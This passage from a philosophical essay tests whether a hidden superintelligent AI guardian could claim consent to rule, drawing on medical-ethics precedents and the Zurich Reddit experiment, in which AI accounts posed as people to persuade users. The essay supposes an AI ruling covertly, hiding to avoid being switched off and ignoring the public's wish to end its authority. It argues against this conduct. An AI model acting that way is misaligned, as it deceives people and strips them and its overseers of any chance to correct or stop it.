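Approval varies widely in other trials. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting* (Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd, 2022) reviewed 27 studies of research in which patients or families gave consent after enrolment. Where people were generally favourable, acceptance ranged from 50% to 95.6%, with the highest figure in a low-risk trial of blood sugar targets in intensive care. In ESCAPE, a trial of removing blood clots from the brains of stroke patients, 78% opposed the way they had been enrolled, though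 no more than 33 people were asked. The operation turned out to work very well, so a good result does not guarantee that people will approve of how researchers got it, although these patients may not have known the result.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues also found evidence that asking for consent at the wrong moment can be pointless. Women who signed consent forms while bleeding heavily after childbirth said they could have been "signing my mortgage away". In another study, 62% of intensive care patients agreed that being asked about research in intensive care was stressful. These findings support waiting to ask people until they are able to think, but not failing to ask them at all.

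### Who is missing from the answers

The plasma survey reached only a minority of the patients or their families. Forty-one of the 169 patients had died, and the interviewer spoke to relatives of just nine of them. Another 32 people declined, and seven more said the death was too painful to discuss. Of the 93 people interviewed, 82 were white and one was Black. Campwala and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a large risk of bias.

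The interviews covered about 41% of the patients. If 88% of those interviewed approved and none of the other patients did, the true approval rate would be about 37%. If all the other patients approved, it would be about 95%. Neither extreme is likely, but we cannot tell from the survey alone where the true rate lies between them.

People with reason to object are more likely to be missing from such a survey. Anyone the treatment killed cannot complain, and a family that feels wronged may hang up. The guardian's record would have the same flaw on a larger scale. People who were alive because it prevented a war could say they were glad, but it would hear nothing from people who died because it let one disaster happen to avoid another. Children who were never born because it changed who met whom would have no view. If the guardian surveyed its subjects and found 90% satisfied, that figure would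 leave out everyone who had died or was never born because of its rule.

### Approval that the act itself produced

Even if every survivor approved, the FDA would not count their approval as genuine consent, because the patients had no chance to prevent the treatment. The agency gave this reason when a trade association asked it to reconsider deferred consent. Chwang, by contrast, thinks later consent of the right kind can justify an act just as earlier consent can.

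In the plasma survey, some people approved of their enrolment when they heard that plasma worked and disapproved when they imagined that it did not. If later approval justifies enrolling people, then whether a paramedic acted rightly in 2015 depends on a result that nobody knew until the trial was over. The paramedic did the same thing for the same reasons either way. It makes more sense to think that the results changed how people felt about the decision without changing whether it was right.

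Forgiving someone is different from having permitted them to act, and a paramedic deciding what to do needs to know what is permitted now. Ordinary moral luck is therefore a weak defense of later consent, even though we more readily forgive a driver who speeds to hospital if the passenger lives.

Later approval is better as evidence. A patient who wakes up and says "I'm glad you did that" gives the doctor a reason to think he would have said yes beforehand. That reason is weaker if the treatment changed the standards he judges it by. Plasma saves a man's life but leaves his religion, his politics and his feelings about doctors much as they were, so he judges his enrolment by roughly the standards he would have used before the accident. If a drug restarted the heart but also made patients permanently trusting, they would approve of having received it, but the drug itself would be partly the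 cause of their approval.

The first few years of a guardian's rule might resemble the plasma case, since people could still judge the rule by standards the guardian had not given them. The rule is closer to the drug case for generations that grow up under it because, as explained earlier, their agreement is weaker evidence.

Parents also shape the children who later thank them, and we do not condemn them for it. Small children have no earlier standards to override, and somebody has to raise them. Parents may act because their children cannot yet decide for themselves, whether or not the children later thank them. That justification does not extend to adults under hidden rule, who can already decide for themselves.

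### Therapeutic privilege

The exception for emergency research covers acting before anyone can ask for consent, but not keeping quiet afterwards. The guardian's closest medical precedent for keeping quiet is *therapeutic privilege*, which lets a doctor withhold information from a patient who could understand it, on the grounds that hearing it would do serious harm.

The best-known statement of the limits on treating patients without their consent comes from *Canterbury v. Spence*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1972. Jerry Canterbury was 19 when a surgeon operated on his back without telling him that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. He fell from his hospital bed soon afterwards and was left partly paralysed. The court held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant. It allowed doctors to withhold this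 information when the patient is unconscious and delay would be dangerous, or when disclosure itself would harm the patient, for instance by making a frightened person too distressed to decide rationally.

The court saw that a broad version of this licence would defeat the duty to inform. It therefore ruled that a doctor may not withhold information merely because the patient might then refuse a treatment the doctor considers necessary.

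The UK Supreme Court took the same position in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, partly because she thought women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court held that Montgomery should have been told, and that the therapeutic exception does not let doctors prevent a patient from making a choice just because they think it would be a bad one.

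Doctors now have little privilege to withhold information from patients. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, lets them do so only to avoid serious harm, and does not count a patient becoming upset or refusing treatment as serious harm. The American Medical Association goes further and rejects withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in emergencies when the patient cannot make an informed decision. Doctors may still ask patients how much they want to hear.

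Like Montgomery's obstetrician, a guardian that stays hidden because people would switch it off or stop cooperating with its plans is withholding information for fear of what they would choose. It would have a better case if news of its existence would itself hurt people, say by setting off a worldwide panic. But a doctor who uses the privilege makes a judgment about one patient, usually for a limited time, and leaves notes that colleagues and perhaps a court can read. The risk of panic might justify preparing people gradually for the news, but it would be hard to justify never telling anyone, including the many who would take it calmly.

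Hypothetical consent does have one role in *Canterbury*. A patient who sues over an undisclosed risk must show that a sensible person in his position would have refused the treatment if properly informed. If such a person would have gone ahead anyway, the doctor may not have to pay damages, even though he broke his duty to tell the patient. The fact that people would have agreed can thus reduce what someone owes for not informing them, but it does not permit anyone to withhold the information.

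### Which conditions a hidden guardian could meet

The rules differ in detail, but they share most of their conditions. The table leaves out those that make sense only for research.

| Condition | Where it applies | Could a hidden guardian meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| People face grave and urgent danger | US, EU | In some emergencies |
| There is no time to ask them | US, EU, Helsinki | In some emergencies, but not for continuing rule |
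| Someone who can speak for them decides, if there is time | US, EU, Helsinki | No, unless it reveals itself to that person |
| The act can be expected to benefit the people it is done to | US, EU; Helsinki allows minimal risk instead | For many people, but not for those it sacrifices for others |
| The risks are reasonable or minimal | US, EU, Helsinki | Perhaps, but nobody else could check |
| An independent committee reviews the plan and can stop it | US, Helsinki | No |
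| The community hears about the plan beforehand | US, Helsinki | No |
| Known objections count | EU; US where a relative objects | Only if it gives up ruling those who object |
| People learn what happened as soon as possible | US, EU; implied by Helsinki | No |
| People can refuse to let it continue | US, EU, Helsinki | No |

If a hidden guardian stopped an accidental missile launch with seconds to spare, it would meet the conditions about danger and time, and probably those about benefit and risk. It could meet the condition about telling people by announcing afterward what it had done, but then it would no longer be hidden. Secrecy makes most of the conditions it fails impossible to meet, so being wiser or kinder would not help.

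These rules mostly govern experiments, and the rules for ordinary emergency care are looser. Doctors can restart a stranger's heart without first holding a public meeting, and the FDA itself pointed out that doctors routinely treat people who cannot consent. So the guardian might argue that it is more like a doctor giving a treatment that works. But nobody has ever tried secret rule by a superintelligent AI, so calling it a proven treatment means accepting the guardian's word on what a trial would test. Even in ordinary emergency care, a patient who regains consciousness can ask what the doctors did to him, and they have to stop if he refuses further treatment.

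## Consenting in advance to be deceived

Patients in emergency research cannot answer. Psychologists often have a problem closer to the guardian's, because they could easily ask the people they study, but telling them what the study is about would ruin it. Some researchers partly solve this problem by warning people that a study involves deception, without saying what the deception is, and letting them decide whether to take part.

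### Why deception conflicts with informed consent

A biopsy can still be useful when the patient knows everything about it, but a deception usually stops working once its target knows about it, so researchers who need people to believe something false about a study cannot also inform them fully. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* (Um 2024) adds that researchers can't tell whether a person is willing unless they ask, and that they can't undo the deception afterwards.

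The conflict is sharpest in research on placebos, dummy treatments with no active ingredient. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) describes a design that separates a drug's chemical effect from the effect of people's expectations. Researchers tell half the participants they are getting the drug and the other half they are getting a placebo. Within each half, they tell the truth to some people and lie to the rest. An ordinary placebo trial involves no such lie, because everyone knows they might get either.

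Researchers have not always admitted the conflict. In one study, asthma patients inhaled salt water after hearing that it was a drug that would open or narrow their airways. According to the published report, all of them gave informed consent, although nobody had told them about placebos. In another study, 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome thought they were helping to test four drugs, but they received one drug in two forms and two placebos. Their regular clinic doctor ran the experiment.

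The American Psychological Association lets psychologists deceive people if the study is valuable enough, no honest method would work, and they do not expect the study to cause physical pain or severe distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible and let participants withdraw their data. Miller and colleagues object that these conditions ignore people who might mind taking part in *any* deceptive study, who get no chance to say so. Like a hidden guardian, researchers who meet these conditions conceal something and also conceal that they are doing so.

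### Second order consent

The bioethicist David Wendler (1996) proposed that researchers should at least tell people before they enrol that a study uses deception. People then agree to be deceived without learning the details. Wendler called this *second order consent*. He and Franklin Miller developed the idea in 2004, and it is now usually called *authorized deception*.

Miller and colleagues suggest wording for the consent form. Prospective participants read that the investigators have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study because valid results require it. They also read that an independent ethics committee has confirmed that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately, and that an investigator will explain the misdescribed parts at the end. So people who sign know that they are being deceived and what limits apply to the deception, but not what the lie is.

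Consent to being deceived has to be worded bluntly to work. Researchers in one amphetamine study told participants that some information "may be inaccurate". Miller and colleagues call this an understatement, since the researchers were going to lie to many of the participants.

Miller and colleagues accept that this is less than fully informed consent. They also respond to the worry that a warning would put volunteers off. If it did, they argue, that would suggest that people do not want researchers to deceive them, and it would cast doubt on deceiving them without a warning. By the same reasoning, if the guardian withholds even a general warning because it expects people to object, it can hardly claim that they would agree.

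Um thinks the model wording is still too vague, because people agree to deception in general without knowing what it might be about. He suggests naming the subject of the deception. Poker players agree to be misled about each other's cards, but not to let someone keep an extra card up a sleeve. Researchers could likewise tell people that they may be deceived only about how well a pill works. In some studies they could avoid lying by saying that the pill is either a drug or sugar.

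### Whether a warning spoils the results

Researchers' practical reason for not warning people about deception was that suspicious participants might behave differently. In one of two early tests of this described by Miller and colleagues, Holmes and Bennett told psychology students to expect between two and eight painful electric shocks after a red light came on, but gave them none. Students who had heard beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception reported as much anxiety as the others, and their pulse and breathing were no different.

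That was a mild warning, since it did not refer to the experiment the students were in. Wiener and Erker used a stronger one. They gave 68 psychology students transcripts from a real rape trial, told some of them the wrong verdict, and asked who was responsible for what had happened. Half the students had signed a form warning that "you may be purposefully misinformed", but their answers did not differ from the other half's. However, psychology students know that psychologists sometimes lie to them, so even the unwarned students may have been on their guard.

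*Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process* (Martin and Katz, 2010) tested the wording that Miller and colleagues had proposed. The researchers told 40 adults, mostly students, that the study was about a new painkilling cream called Alevocaine, which was really a moisturizer. An experimenter in a white coat applied it to one patch of each person's forearm and a "control cream", the same moisturizer, to another. The experimenter then secretly heated the Alevocaine patch less than the other, so that the cream seemed to work. In the final test both patches got the same heat, and participants rated the pain from 0 to 10.

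Half the participants read the warning on their consent form and also heard it read aloud. They rated the pain 1.05 points lower on the Alevocaine patch, while those who were not warned rated it 1.40 points lower. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a large difference. Judging by how much individual scores varied, the warning might have reduced the placebo effect by as much as 1.6 points or increased it by as much as 0.9.

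Even so, these experiments are some evidence against the claim that a general warning would stop the deception from working. People who knew that something was false mostly behaved as if they did not. The guardian could fairly reply that they had little reason to investigate, because the session was short and only a cream was at stake. Still, 85% of the people Martin and Katz warned said they had wondered which parts of the study were false. People who received a similar warning about their government would have years to find out which parts of what it told them were false.

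### How people feel about it afterwards

Everyone Martin and Katz warned still chose to take part, and nobody in either group withdrew their data. Of those warned, 90% said the warning had made them curious, 30% anxious and 5% angry. Both groups were in a better mood after learning the truth than at the start, perhaps because the painful part was over.

At the end, Martin and Katz asked everyone about the warning:

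| Preference | Warned (20 people) | Not warned (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly prefer a warning | 13 | 3 |
| No strong preference | 6 | 7 |
| Prefer no warning | 1 | 10 |

Most people seem to have preferred whatever had happened to them. Seven of the warned participants said that without the warning they would have felt angry, cheated or disappointed, but nobody in the unwarned group reported feeling that way. The wording of the questions probably contributed to the preference. Martin and Katz asked the warned group whether they would rather *not* have known, and the unwarned group whether they would rather have known, so in both groups "no" meant preferring what the researchers had done. The unwarned participants may also have been polite because they were answering the person who had just deceived them.

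A guardian that revealed itself and asked people whether they minded would be in the position of that experimenter. It could expect many of them to say they did not mind, but the same people might have answered differently if it had warned them first.

People who consider deception before it happens are less forgiving, at least where they have more to lose. In *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* (2007), Dowrick, Hughes and colleagues interviewed 14 family doctors, eight psychiatrists and five patients who had been depressed. Nearly all rejected a trial in which patients would be lied to about whether they were taking an antidepressant and told the truth only afterwards. They did not object to deception as such, and many mentioned white lies and doctors who leave things out. More accepted authorized deception than any other kind, though some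 thought patients would guess the secret and make the trial pointless.

The doctors and patients disagreed about whether doctors should know which patients the researchers were deceiving. Many of the doctors preferred not to know, so that they would not feel dishonest. The patients tended to want their doctor to know, because they thought a doctor who knew could protect them.

### What an explanation can repair

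*Debriefing* means telling participants afterwards what was really going on. Um quotes a list of its purposes from Sommers and Miller (2013): correcting false beliefs, easing distress, making researchers justify themselves to the people they deceived, and giving those people back some control by letting them withdraw their data. Miller, Gluck and Wendler (2008), in *Debriefing and accountability in deceptive research*, think researchers also owe participants an apology.

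Debriefing may not make up for missing consent. Northern Illinois University, in its guidelines for researchers, treats the offer to let participants withdraw their data as compensation for not having asked beforehand. Um disagrees because participants at a debriefing can understand, forgive or put up with what happened, but can no longer decline to take part. Similarly, if someone takes money without permission, the owner's later forgiveness does not turn the theft into a loan. Um also doubts that researchers can sincerely apologize for something they planned and would do again.

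Chwang, who defends later consent, would say this is too strict. But even if he is right, participants who do not consent afterwards have no remedy.

Researchers sometimes skip the debriefing. They may worry that participants will tell future participants what to expect, or they may have no way to contact people. Learning the truth can also hurt participants more than the deception did, and Radford University accepts this as a reason not to debrief them. For example, a man might be happier not knowing that researchers had picked him because strangers rated him unattractive. According to *Deceiving Without Debriefing* (2013), a commentary in *The American Journal of Bioethics*, US federal rules require an explanation only when it is "appropriate".

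Sommers and Miller think current debriefing practice is too lax. They would let researchers skip debriefing only if it is impracticable, the deception is innocuous and no reasonable person would object to having been in the study. The guardian stays silent because it fears that people who know will tell others and that the news will upset them, which resemble the reasons Sommers and Miller reject. It would also fail all three conditions, because it could easily tell everyone, ruling people in secret is not innocuous, and at least some of those who would object are reasonable.

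### The Zurich experiment

In April 2025 the moderators of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, told its 3.8 million members that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on them. People post an opinion on the forum and invite others to argue against it. The researchers wanted to know how well AI could change people's minds. They posted AI-written replies there from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

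Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the researchers began with 34 accounts, 21 of which were blocked within two weeks in a way that hid their comments from other users. The other 13 posted most of the roughly 1,700 comments that the moderators counted. The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. A second AI system went through users' old posts to guess their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the replies could play on these. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the researchers' instructions to that system, which falsely said that the users had "provided informed consent" and that it should therefore not worry about ethics or privacy.

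The researchers argued that people who know they are in a persuasion study behave differently than they would with a real manipulator, who would not warn them. They also pointed out that they had read every comment before posting it to check that it was harmless, and that users of this forum ask for arguments against their views. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes their apology for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, though they thought the importance of the subject justified breaking it.

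Many users were angry. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, said he felt violated, although he thought the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI. He had joined the forum because it seemed like a safe place for people to talk to other people. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were not arguing with bots.

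The university first gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended the study, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. Its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to obey the forum's rules, but that advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said the committee would be stricter in future and consult online communities before such experiments.

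### How good the researchers' guess was

Someone planning this study might well have guessed that the users would agree to it, because the users had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, the comments were screened, and the research was useful. But the moderators say that they would have refused. They were not simply hostile to research, since they had often helped researchers who asked them first.

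We don't know how many ordinary users would have refused. No one surveyed them beforehand, and the people who posted some 1,500 comments on the announcement were probably angrier than those who said nothing. But the forum already had a rule against undisclosed AI, so the researchers did not need a survey to learn the community's position. Anyone who claims that the users would have consented has to disregard that rule.

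The guardian may be in the same position. Most countries have laws against rigging elections and against officials taking secret instructions from outsiders. People wrote those laws with human offenders in mind, but the laws are better evidence of what people think about hidden influence than a prediction by whoever wants to use it.

Um argues that even a correct guess about most people would not be enough. Suppose a researcher doesn't mention that the laboratory walls are pink, and one participant hates pink so much that she would have stayed away. The researcher has done nothing dishonest, because nobody can mention everything. But if the researcher deliberately deceives her and then says that no reasonable person would mind, he has taken away her chance to refuse for an unreasonable reason, which she was entitled to do. For Um, a lie can wrong her even if the truth would not have changed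 her decision.

The Zurich researchers also seem to have been too quick to conclude that asking for consent was impractical. Others have studied AI persuasion with people who had agreed to take part. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) waited until the end to tell participants whether a human or an AI had been trying to persuade them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned participants beforehand that some information might be inaccurate, and gave those who had heard false claims a correction before they left.

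The Zurich team considered short studies like these too artificial. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use as they liked. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. All the participants had agreed beforehand to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information. This warning was weaker than Wendler's, but the experiment could still be run with it.

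The hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues say this is because the subject seldom came up, so 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it, and because the chatbot's arguments did little to persuade those who did. They acknowledge that knowing about the study may have made people more resistant, which is what the Zurich researchers feared. People also knew they were talking to a chatbot, whereas the Zurich study depended on users believing the AI was a person. Still, the Zurich team could have set up a debating forum for volunteers and warned them that some members might not be who they said they were.

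The volunteers would have had to include everyone on the forum, because AI accounts affect people who only read the discussion. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI's comments, suggests that individual consent may be too narrow a standard for such research and that future guidelines may also have to require researchers to consult the community.

### A consent form for the guardian

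The guardian could try to follow Wendler's advice by arranging for every adult to receive a notice that they could sign or refuse. The notice would state that some of what people are told about how the world is governed is deliberately false, that this is necessary, that an independent committee has checked the risks, and that an explanation will follow. A guardian that did this would be less hidden than the one we have been considering, but it would still have trouble keeping the promises in the notice.

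Velez and colleagues emailed nearly five million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Most of the others probably ignored the email, but the study could go ahead without them and left them alone. The guardian could not leave out people who refuse to sign, just as it could not leave out people who opt out.

The guardian would also need a committee that knew the whole truth and had no stake in the answer. It could perhaps reveal itself to a few trustworthy people and ask them to judge. That would be better than judging its own case, but the public could not know whom it had picked or whether they were free to disagree. The Zurich committee disagreed with part of the researchers' plan, but this made no difference because the committee could not stop them. The guardian's committee would be just as powerless unless it could switch the guardian off.

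The promise about risks is even harder to keep. Martin and Katz could describe the risks of their study honestly because the moisturizer they lied about was harmless. The main risks of hidden rule are that the guardian is mistaken or less kind than it seems, and that nobody will be able to correct it. The guardian can't describe those risks without revealing that it exists.

Naming the subject of the deception, as Um advises, would not help much. A public might agree to let its government mislead people about where the army is and still expect the truth about everything else. But the guardian's secret is about who makes the decisions, and that affects every subject on which it acts.

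The guardian might object that research needs all these safeguards only because researchers deceive people for the benefit of science, while the guardian deceives them for their own good. Miller and colleagues agree that people usually excuse white lies this way. But they worry especially about deception by a doctor who is already treating the participants, as with the 13 women, because patients depend on their doctors and expect the truth from them. They think someone else should run such experiments. Everyone would depend on the guardian far more than on any doctor, and there is nobody else to take its place.

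Finally, the notice includes a promise of an explanation. Martin and Katz gave theirs at the end of the session, when people could still ask questions and withdraw their data. Hidden rule has no set end, and if the guardian waited a century to explain, nearly everyone who had signed would be dead.

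## Binding oneself in advance to an unnamed protector

A guardian that already rules in secret cannot ask for permission without revealing itself. The public could avoid this problem by voting before any guardian exists. Suppose every adult votes on this proposal: "A protector may prevent wars and epidemics. Nobody will announce what it is, how it works or when it begins." If people vote yes, they have actually consented to something, and nobody has to predict what they would have said.

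The voters have also left the protector's identity, methods and start date unspecified. People often vote to create an office without knowing who will hold it, and they may leave its methods open if they set limits on them. Omitting the start date is more serious than it looks, because the protector never announces itself and the voters could never tell whether they were living under it. Employees can meaningfully agree to fire drills without knowing the dates, but they find out about each drill when the bell rings.

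### Choosing how to be asked

Medical researchers have a similar problem with stored samples and health records, which may be useful for studies nobody has thought of yet. They can ask for *specific consent* to each use, or ask once for either *broad consent*, which covers certain kinds of research, or *blanket consent*, which covers any future use. According to *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, broad consent usually comes with limits, such as a ban on commercial use, and safeguards, such as ethics review or a right to withdraw.

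Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, propose *meta-consent*, which lets each person decide how, and for which matters, researchers will ask for their consent in future. Someone might give blanket consent to public research but want companies to ask every time. People can change their choices whenever they like, and they get regular reminders to review them.

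Ploug and Holm tested the idea with a phone app. They invited 1,000 Danes, and 221 completed it. Their choices depended heavily on who would be using the data:

| Choice | Public research | Private commercial research |
|---|---|---|
| Never allow it | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Ask me every time (specific) | 29.9% | 62.0% |
| Ask me rarely (broad) | 23.5% | 18.6% |
| Always allow it (blanket) | 45.2% | 15.4% |

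Nearly half were willing to consent to public research that nobody had described to them, which gives some support to the case for the protector. But only 15% would do the same for a company, and voters can't tell from the ballot whether the protector belongs to a government, a company or nobody.

Surveys differ on how often people want to be asked for consent. Of 5,086 people in *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks*, 39.0% wanted a request for each new project and 17.7% wanted only one request. In *Dynamic consent, communication and return of results in large-scale health data reuse*, 69.8% preferred consenting to a broad range of research questions over hearing the specific question first. Far fewer people accept not being asked at all. Cumyn, Dault and colleagues (2021), in *Citizens, Research Ethics Committee Members and Researchers' Attitude Toward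 Information and Consent*, asked 387 residents of Quebec about research using data that could identify them. The research was acceptable to 90.4% if researchers told people and asked for consent, to 27.4% if researchers told people without asking, and to 14.8% if they did neither.

A yes to a vague request may also mean that people did not look for the details. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, studied 18,212 Australians who had genetic screening. About three quarters gave broad consent and answered none of ten optional questions about how others might use their data. Among those who enrolled through the main website and answered nothing, 91% had never opened the page with the questions. A technical problem showed the questions automatically to 86 other people, and 87% of them answered. Of everyone who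 answered, 57.5% wanted to hear about every use of their data, and only 33.7% would let companies have it. People who seek out the questions probably care more than average, so these last two figures may not hold for those who didn't answer.

### Whether consent needs content

*Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* reports the objection that meta-consent does not make future uses any easier to foresee. If people don't know what they are permitting, choosing how to permit it seems to mean little. Ploug and Holm answer that people can decide based on general information about future research, and that anyone who wants to know more can insist on specific consent.

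The philosopher Neil Manson opposes meta-consent, but in *The biobank consent debate* he agrees that broad consent can be informed, as long as donors hear the truth about the kinds of use, the kinds of user and the range of purposes. On this view, the limits on use give consent its content. A donor who lets public universities use her blood to study heart disease does not know which studies they will do, but she knows that an insurance company may not have it, whereas a donor who lets anyone use her blood for any good purpose has ruled out almost nothing.

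The two purposes named on the ballot do little to limit the protector. So many things affect the chance of war that the protector could cite preventing war as a reason for choosing presidents or keeping someone from taking a job abroad. The voters would also have to say what the protector may not do, even to prevent a war.

Manson thinks researchers need not let donors design their own terms. Suppose a woman will lend her camera only to someone who will call her before using it in the rain. A friend who expects to be out of reach can decline and borrow someone else's without wronging her. Researchers who collect blood samples can likewise recruit other donors. A protector that rules everyone cannot turn to other people instead, so Manson's reason does not extend to it.

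Even limited consent can go out of date. *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research* argues that broad consent weakens as methods, purposes, types of data and oversight change. People who voted for "preventing epidemics" might have pictured vaccines and quarantines. Forty years later, the protector might read the same words as permission to alter everyone's immune system.

### Tying oneself to the mast

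A supporter of the protector might accept all these limits but still not let the public change its mind. The supporter could argue that people may want protection from their own later objections, as Ulysses (Odysseus) did when he had himself tied to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gives the order or the one who begs for release. The natural answer is that the Sirens' song clouds his judgment. It also matters that he knew who would hold him, and that the ropes would come off once the ship had passed.

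In *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), the social theorist Jon Elster explains that people use *precommitment*, or binding themselves in advance, to guard against passion, changes in their preferences and inconsistency over time. They may remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from knowing that it exists. A public that voted never to learn about its protector would be using the last method.

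Elster came to doubt that the story of Ulysses applies to whole societies. The historian Jens Arup Seip influenced him by remarking that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. If two thirds of voters choose the protector, they also bind the third who did not.

The clearest real cases of self-binding come from psychiatry. In a *self-binding directive*, or Ulysses contract, a patient who is well authorizes treatment that she may refuse when she is ill. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* notes that patients cannot revoke such a directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) draws on an online survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77% of whom thought such directives were a good idea. Among the supporters who clearly explained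 their view, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. Among the 65 opponents who clearly explained theirs, 40% said that their thinking when ill was still valid.

The respondents were volunteers from a charity's mailing list, but many had relevant experience, since 62% of those who gave reasons had been in hospital for their illness. Nobody voting on a protector would have lived under one. Approving of a directive is also different from signing one. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, yet *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few people have completed one, though practical barriers may explain this.

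In *Covert Treatment in Psychiatry* (2008), the psychiatrist Ajai Singh defends hiding medicine from some psychotic patients and includes an advance directive authorizing it for himself. If he develops a psychosis, loses insight, refuses treatment and becomes, for example, suicidal or dangerous to others, his doctors may treat him covertly until he understands his illness well enough to consent. A proxy, such as his spouse or a friend, makes the decision, but must consult his psychiatrist and may need a second opinion.

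This is probably the closest precedent for the ballot, because Singh agrees to something that will happen without his knowledge. But he specifies what will start the treatment, what will end it and who will decide, and he insists that covert treatment be temporary. The practice is also controversial among psychiatrists. Latha (2010), in *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry*, warns that patients who discover such treatment may lose trust in the whole team. Latha also mentions Thomas Szasz, a fierce critic of psychiatry, who wanted people to use directives to rule out future treatment. A public could likewise bind itself in advance never to accept a hidden ruler.

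### The Russian nobleman

Singh's doctors may ignore his refusal because psychosis has impaired his judgment. A public might be in a similar condition for a few weeks after a catastrophe, and could guard against this by requiring a six-month wait before any repeal. But people who calmly decide after thirty years that they no longer want a protector are not ill. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, notes that most of us think a person of sound mind can always release others from their promises to him. He then gives an example in which this is less clear.

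A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent even if he later asks for it. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and tells her that he releases her from the promise.

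Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably feel that her husband can't release her from her promise. She made it to the young man she married, and the cynic in front of her may be only his *later self*. Her promise would then be like one to look after the children of a friend who has since died, which nobody can now release her from. This makes sense if a person's survival is a matter of degree, as Parfit thinks a nation's is.

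A protector could likewise say that it made its promise to the people who voted for it, and that their more sceptical successors have no standing to cancel it. But Beck (1989) points out in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit also says we can plausibly bind only our present selves. If the cynic is a different self, the young man gave away land that was not his to give. Similarly, if the later public is the same as the one that voted, it can change its mind, and if it is a different one, the voters had no right to put it under a ruler.

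Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over the years, so perhaps her promise no longer binds her either. An AI that kept rewriting its own methods would have changed at least as much. But the wife loses the estates by keeping her promise, which is some reason to trust her motives, whereas a protector that ignores its release keeps its power.

### If the voters remember

If everyone remembers the vote, they know that a protector may exist, but not whether its builders succeeded or whether it has started operating. This uncertainty preserves some of the benefit of secrecy. Diplomats who know only that something might stop a war cannot rely on it, so they still have a reason to negotiate. Hostile groups would know that there may be something to look for, but not where to look.

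The vote also secures a kind of consent that the original hidden guardian could not get. People can debate the protector openly and campaign to end its authority. If the law gives them a regular chance to object, their silence might come close to meeting Simmons's conditions for tacit consent.

One problem is that whenever a politician loses unexpectedly or a scandal breaks at a convenient moment, some people will suspect the protector, and nobody will be able to tell them whether they are right. A worse problem is that other hidden powers can use the vote to justify themselves. An intelligence agency that blackmails ministers to prevent a war could claim to be the protector the public voted for, and so could a second AI that nobody had authorized. Voters could not refute either claim, because they never learned what their protector is.

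### If the voters forget

Now suppose that after the count, officials destroy the ballots and everyone takes a harmless drug that removes all memory of the vote. The protector then has complete secrecy and can truthfully say that people agreed.

Forgetting alone does not seem to cancel consent. A patient may not remember signing the form for yesterday's operation, but the surgeon still had permission. Parfit similarly doubts that a criminal stops deserving punishment merely by forgetting the crime, and thinks that a change of character matters more.

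But people who have forgotten giving their consent cannot withdraw it. The patient can ask what happened and refuse a second operation, whereas the voters don't know that there is anything to refuse. They also have the same evidence as people who never voted, so they can't distinguish a protector they chose from a usurper who falsely claims that they chose him and forgot.

Everyone would have to take the drug, including those who voted against the protector, because a single person who remembered could tell the rest. This is a further problem, since winning a vote does not normally entitle people to alter the minds of those who lost.

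Singh considers a patient who received electroconvulsive therapy without his own consent and does not remember being in hospital. Singh sees no duty for the doctor to tell the patient if he is well and does not ask, but the doctor must give him the facts if he demands them. By that standard, a protector that heard someone ask "Did we ever vote for this?" would have to answer.

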